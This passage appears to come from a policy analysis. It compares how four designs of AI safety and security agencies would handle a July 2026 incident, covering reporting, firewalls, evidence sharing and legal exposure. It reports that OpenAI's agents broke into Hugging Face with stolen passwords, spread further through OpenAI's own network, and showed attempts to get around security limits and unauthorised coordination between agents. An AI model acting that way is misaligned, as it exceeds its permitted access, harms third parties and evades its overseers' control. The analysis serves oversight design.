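None of the four designs would by itself have protected OpenAI from California, because an international firewall doesn't bind a state prosecutor. A national law could bar prosecutors from using reports to the safety agency but still let them demand the underlying records. Hugging Face could still seek compensation and California could still sue, but neither could use OpenAI's confidential report to build its case.

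### The same incident under four designs

The comparison of designs below assumes that an AI agency (or a pair of them) already existed in July 2026, that the United States belonged to it, and that its treaty banned deliberate attacks but not accidents. It also assumes that the sample referral rule applied wherever there was a firewall. Its conclusions rest on these assumptions, not on evidence about how real agencies behaved.

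Under one chain of command, Hugging Face would have told the agency about the attack by 16 July, and the director could have immediately ordered every developer of advanced agents to search its systems for the stolen passwords. OpenAI might then have found a match on 17 July instead of 20 July. That would have helped, because the agents kept breaking further into OpenAI's own network until 19 July. But the same director could also have accused OpenAI of an attack, so the company's lawyers would have wanted to review every sentence of its account. Staff who noticed strange behaviour in May would have had even less reason to tell the agency.

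**One agency with firewalled departments.** Hugging Face suspects an attack and goes to the security department, while OpenAI suspects an accident and goes to the safety department. Each department has half the evidence, and the firewall stops them from sharing it. The emergency clause lets the safety staff warn Hugging Face, which would bring the two halves together, but only after OpenAI has recognised that something is wrong. The panel finds no clear evidence of an order to attack, so it doesn't refer the report. Inspectors can still demand OpenAI's original logs once Hugging Face tells them whom to ask.

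If **two agencies share a technical service**, the security agency sends Hugging Face's records to the laboratory, and the safety agency sends OpenAI's. Only the laboratory can compare the two sets, so it may find the match first. It then needs permission to tell both agencies, and a dispute over this could waste days. OpenAI could also send only a week of records, as it did with METR and Redwood, and the laboratory might not know what was missing.

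**Two agencies with separate treaties and staff.** OpenAI can report to the safety agency with the least fear that inspectors will read its account. But if the United States has joined only the safety treaty, the security agency has no right to demand anything from the company. Nobody has a duty to compare the two sets of evidence, so the companies have to do it themselves. They did this within a day in July 2026, but both were American and on good terms. If the victim had been a Chinese company, its government might have believed for much longer that it was under attack.

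The table summarises this reasoning. Its entries are expectations, not findings.

| Design | Who hears first | Who may demand data | What the developer risks by reporting | Where delay or silence arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of command | The single agency, from Hugging Face | The director, for any purpose | Its whole account becomes evidence for an accusation | Lawyers delay the account; staff keep earlier warning signs quiet |
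| Firewalled departments | Security hears from Hugging Face, safety from OpenAI | Inspectors may demand original logs but not the report | A leak, or a director who looks over the wall | Each department waits with half the evidence |
| Shared technical service | Each agency hears from one company; the laboratory may match them | The security agency, through its own powers; the laboratory can only ask | The laboratory may identify it before it has reported | Disputes over combining results; incomplete records |
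| Separate treaties and staff | Whichever agency each company chooses | The security agency, but only in states that joined its treaty | Least from the agencies; lawsuits remain | Nobody has to match the evidence; suspicion of a foreign state lasts longer |

The designs differ least over the weeks before the attack, because a company can't report what its leaders haven't understood. OpenAI staff who saw warning signs from late May did not fully inform those who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around security limits or unauthorised coordination between agents. A safety agency could ask all developers to adopt similar rules. But each escalation would create a written record that the company knew of a danger, and a prosecutor could later request that record.
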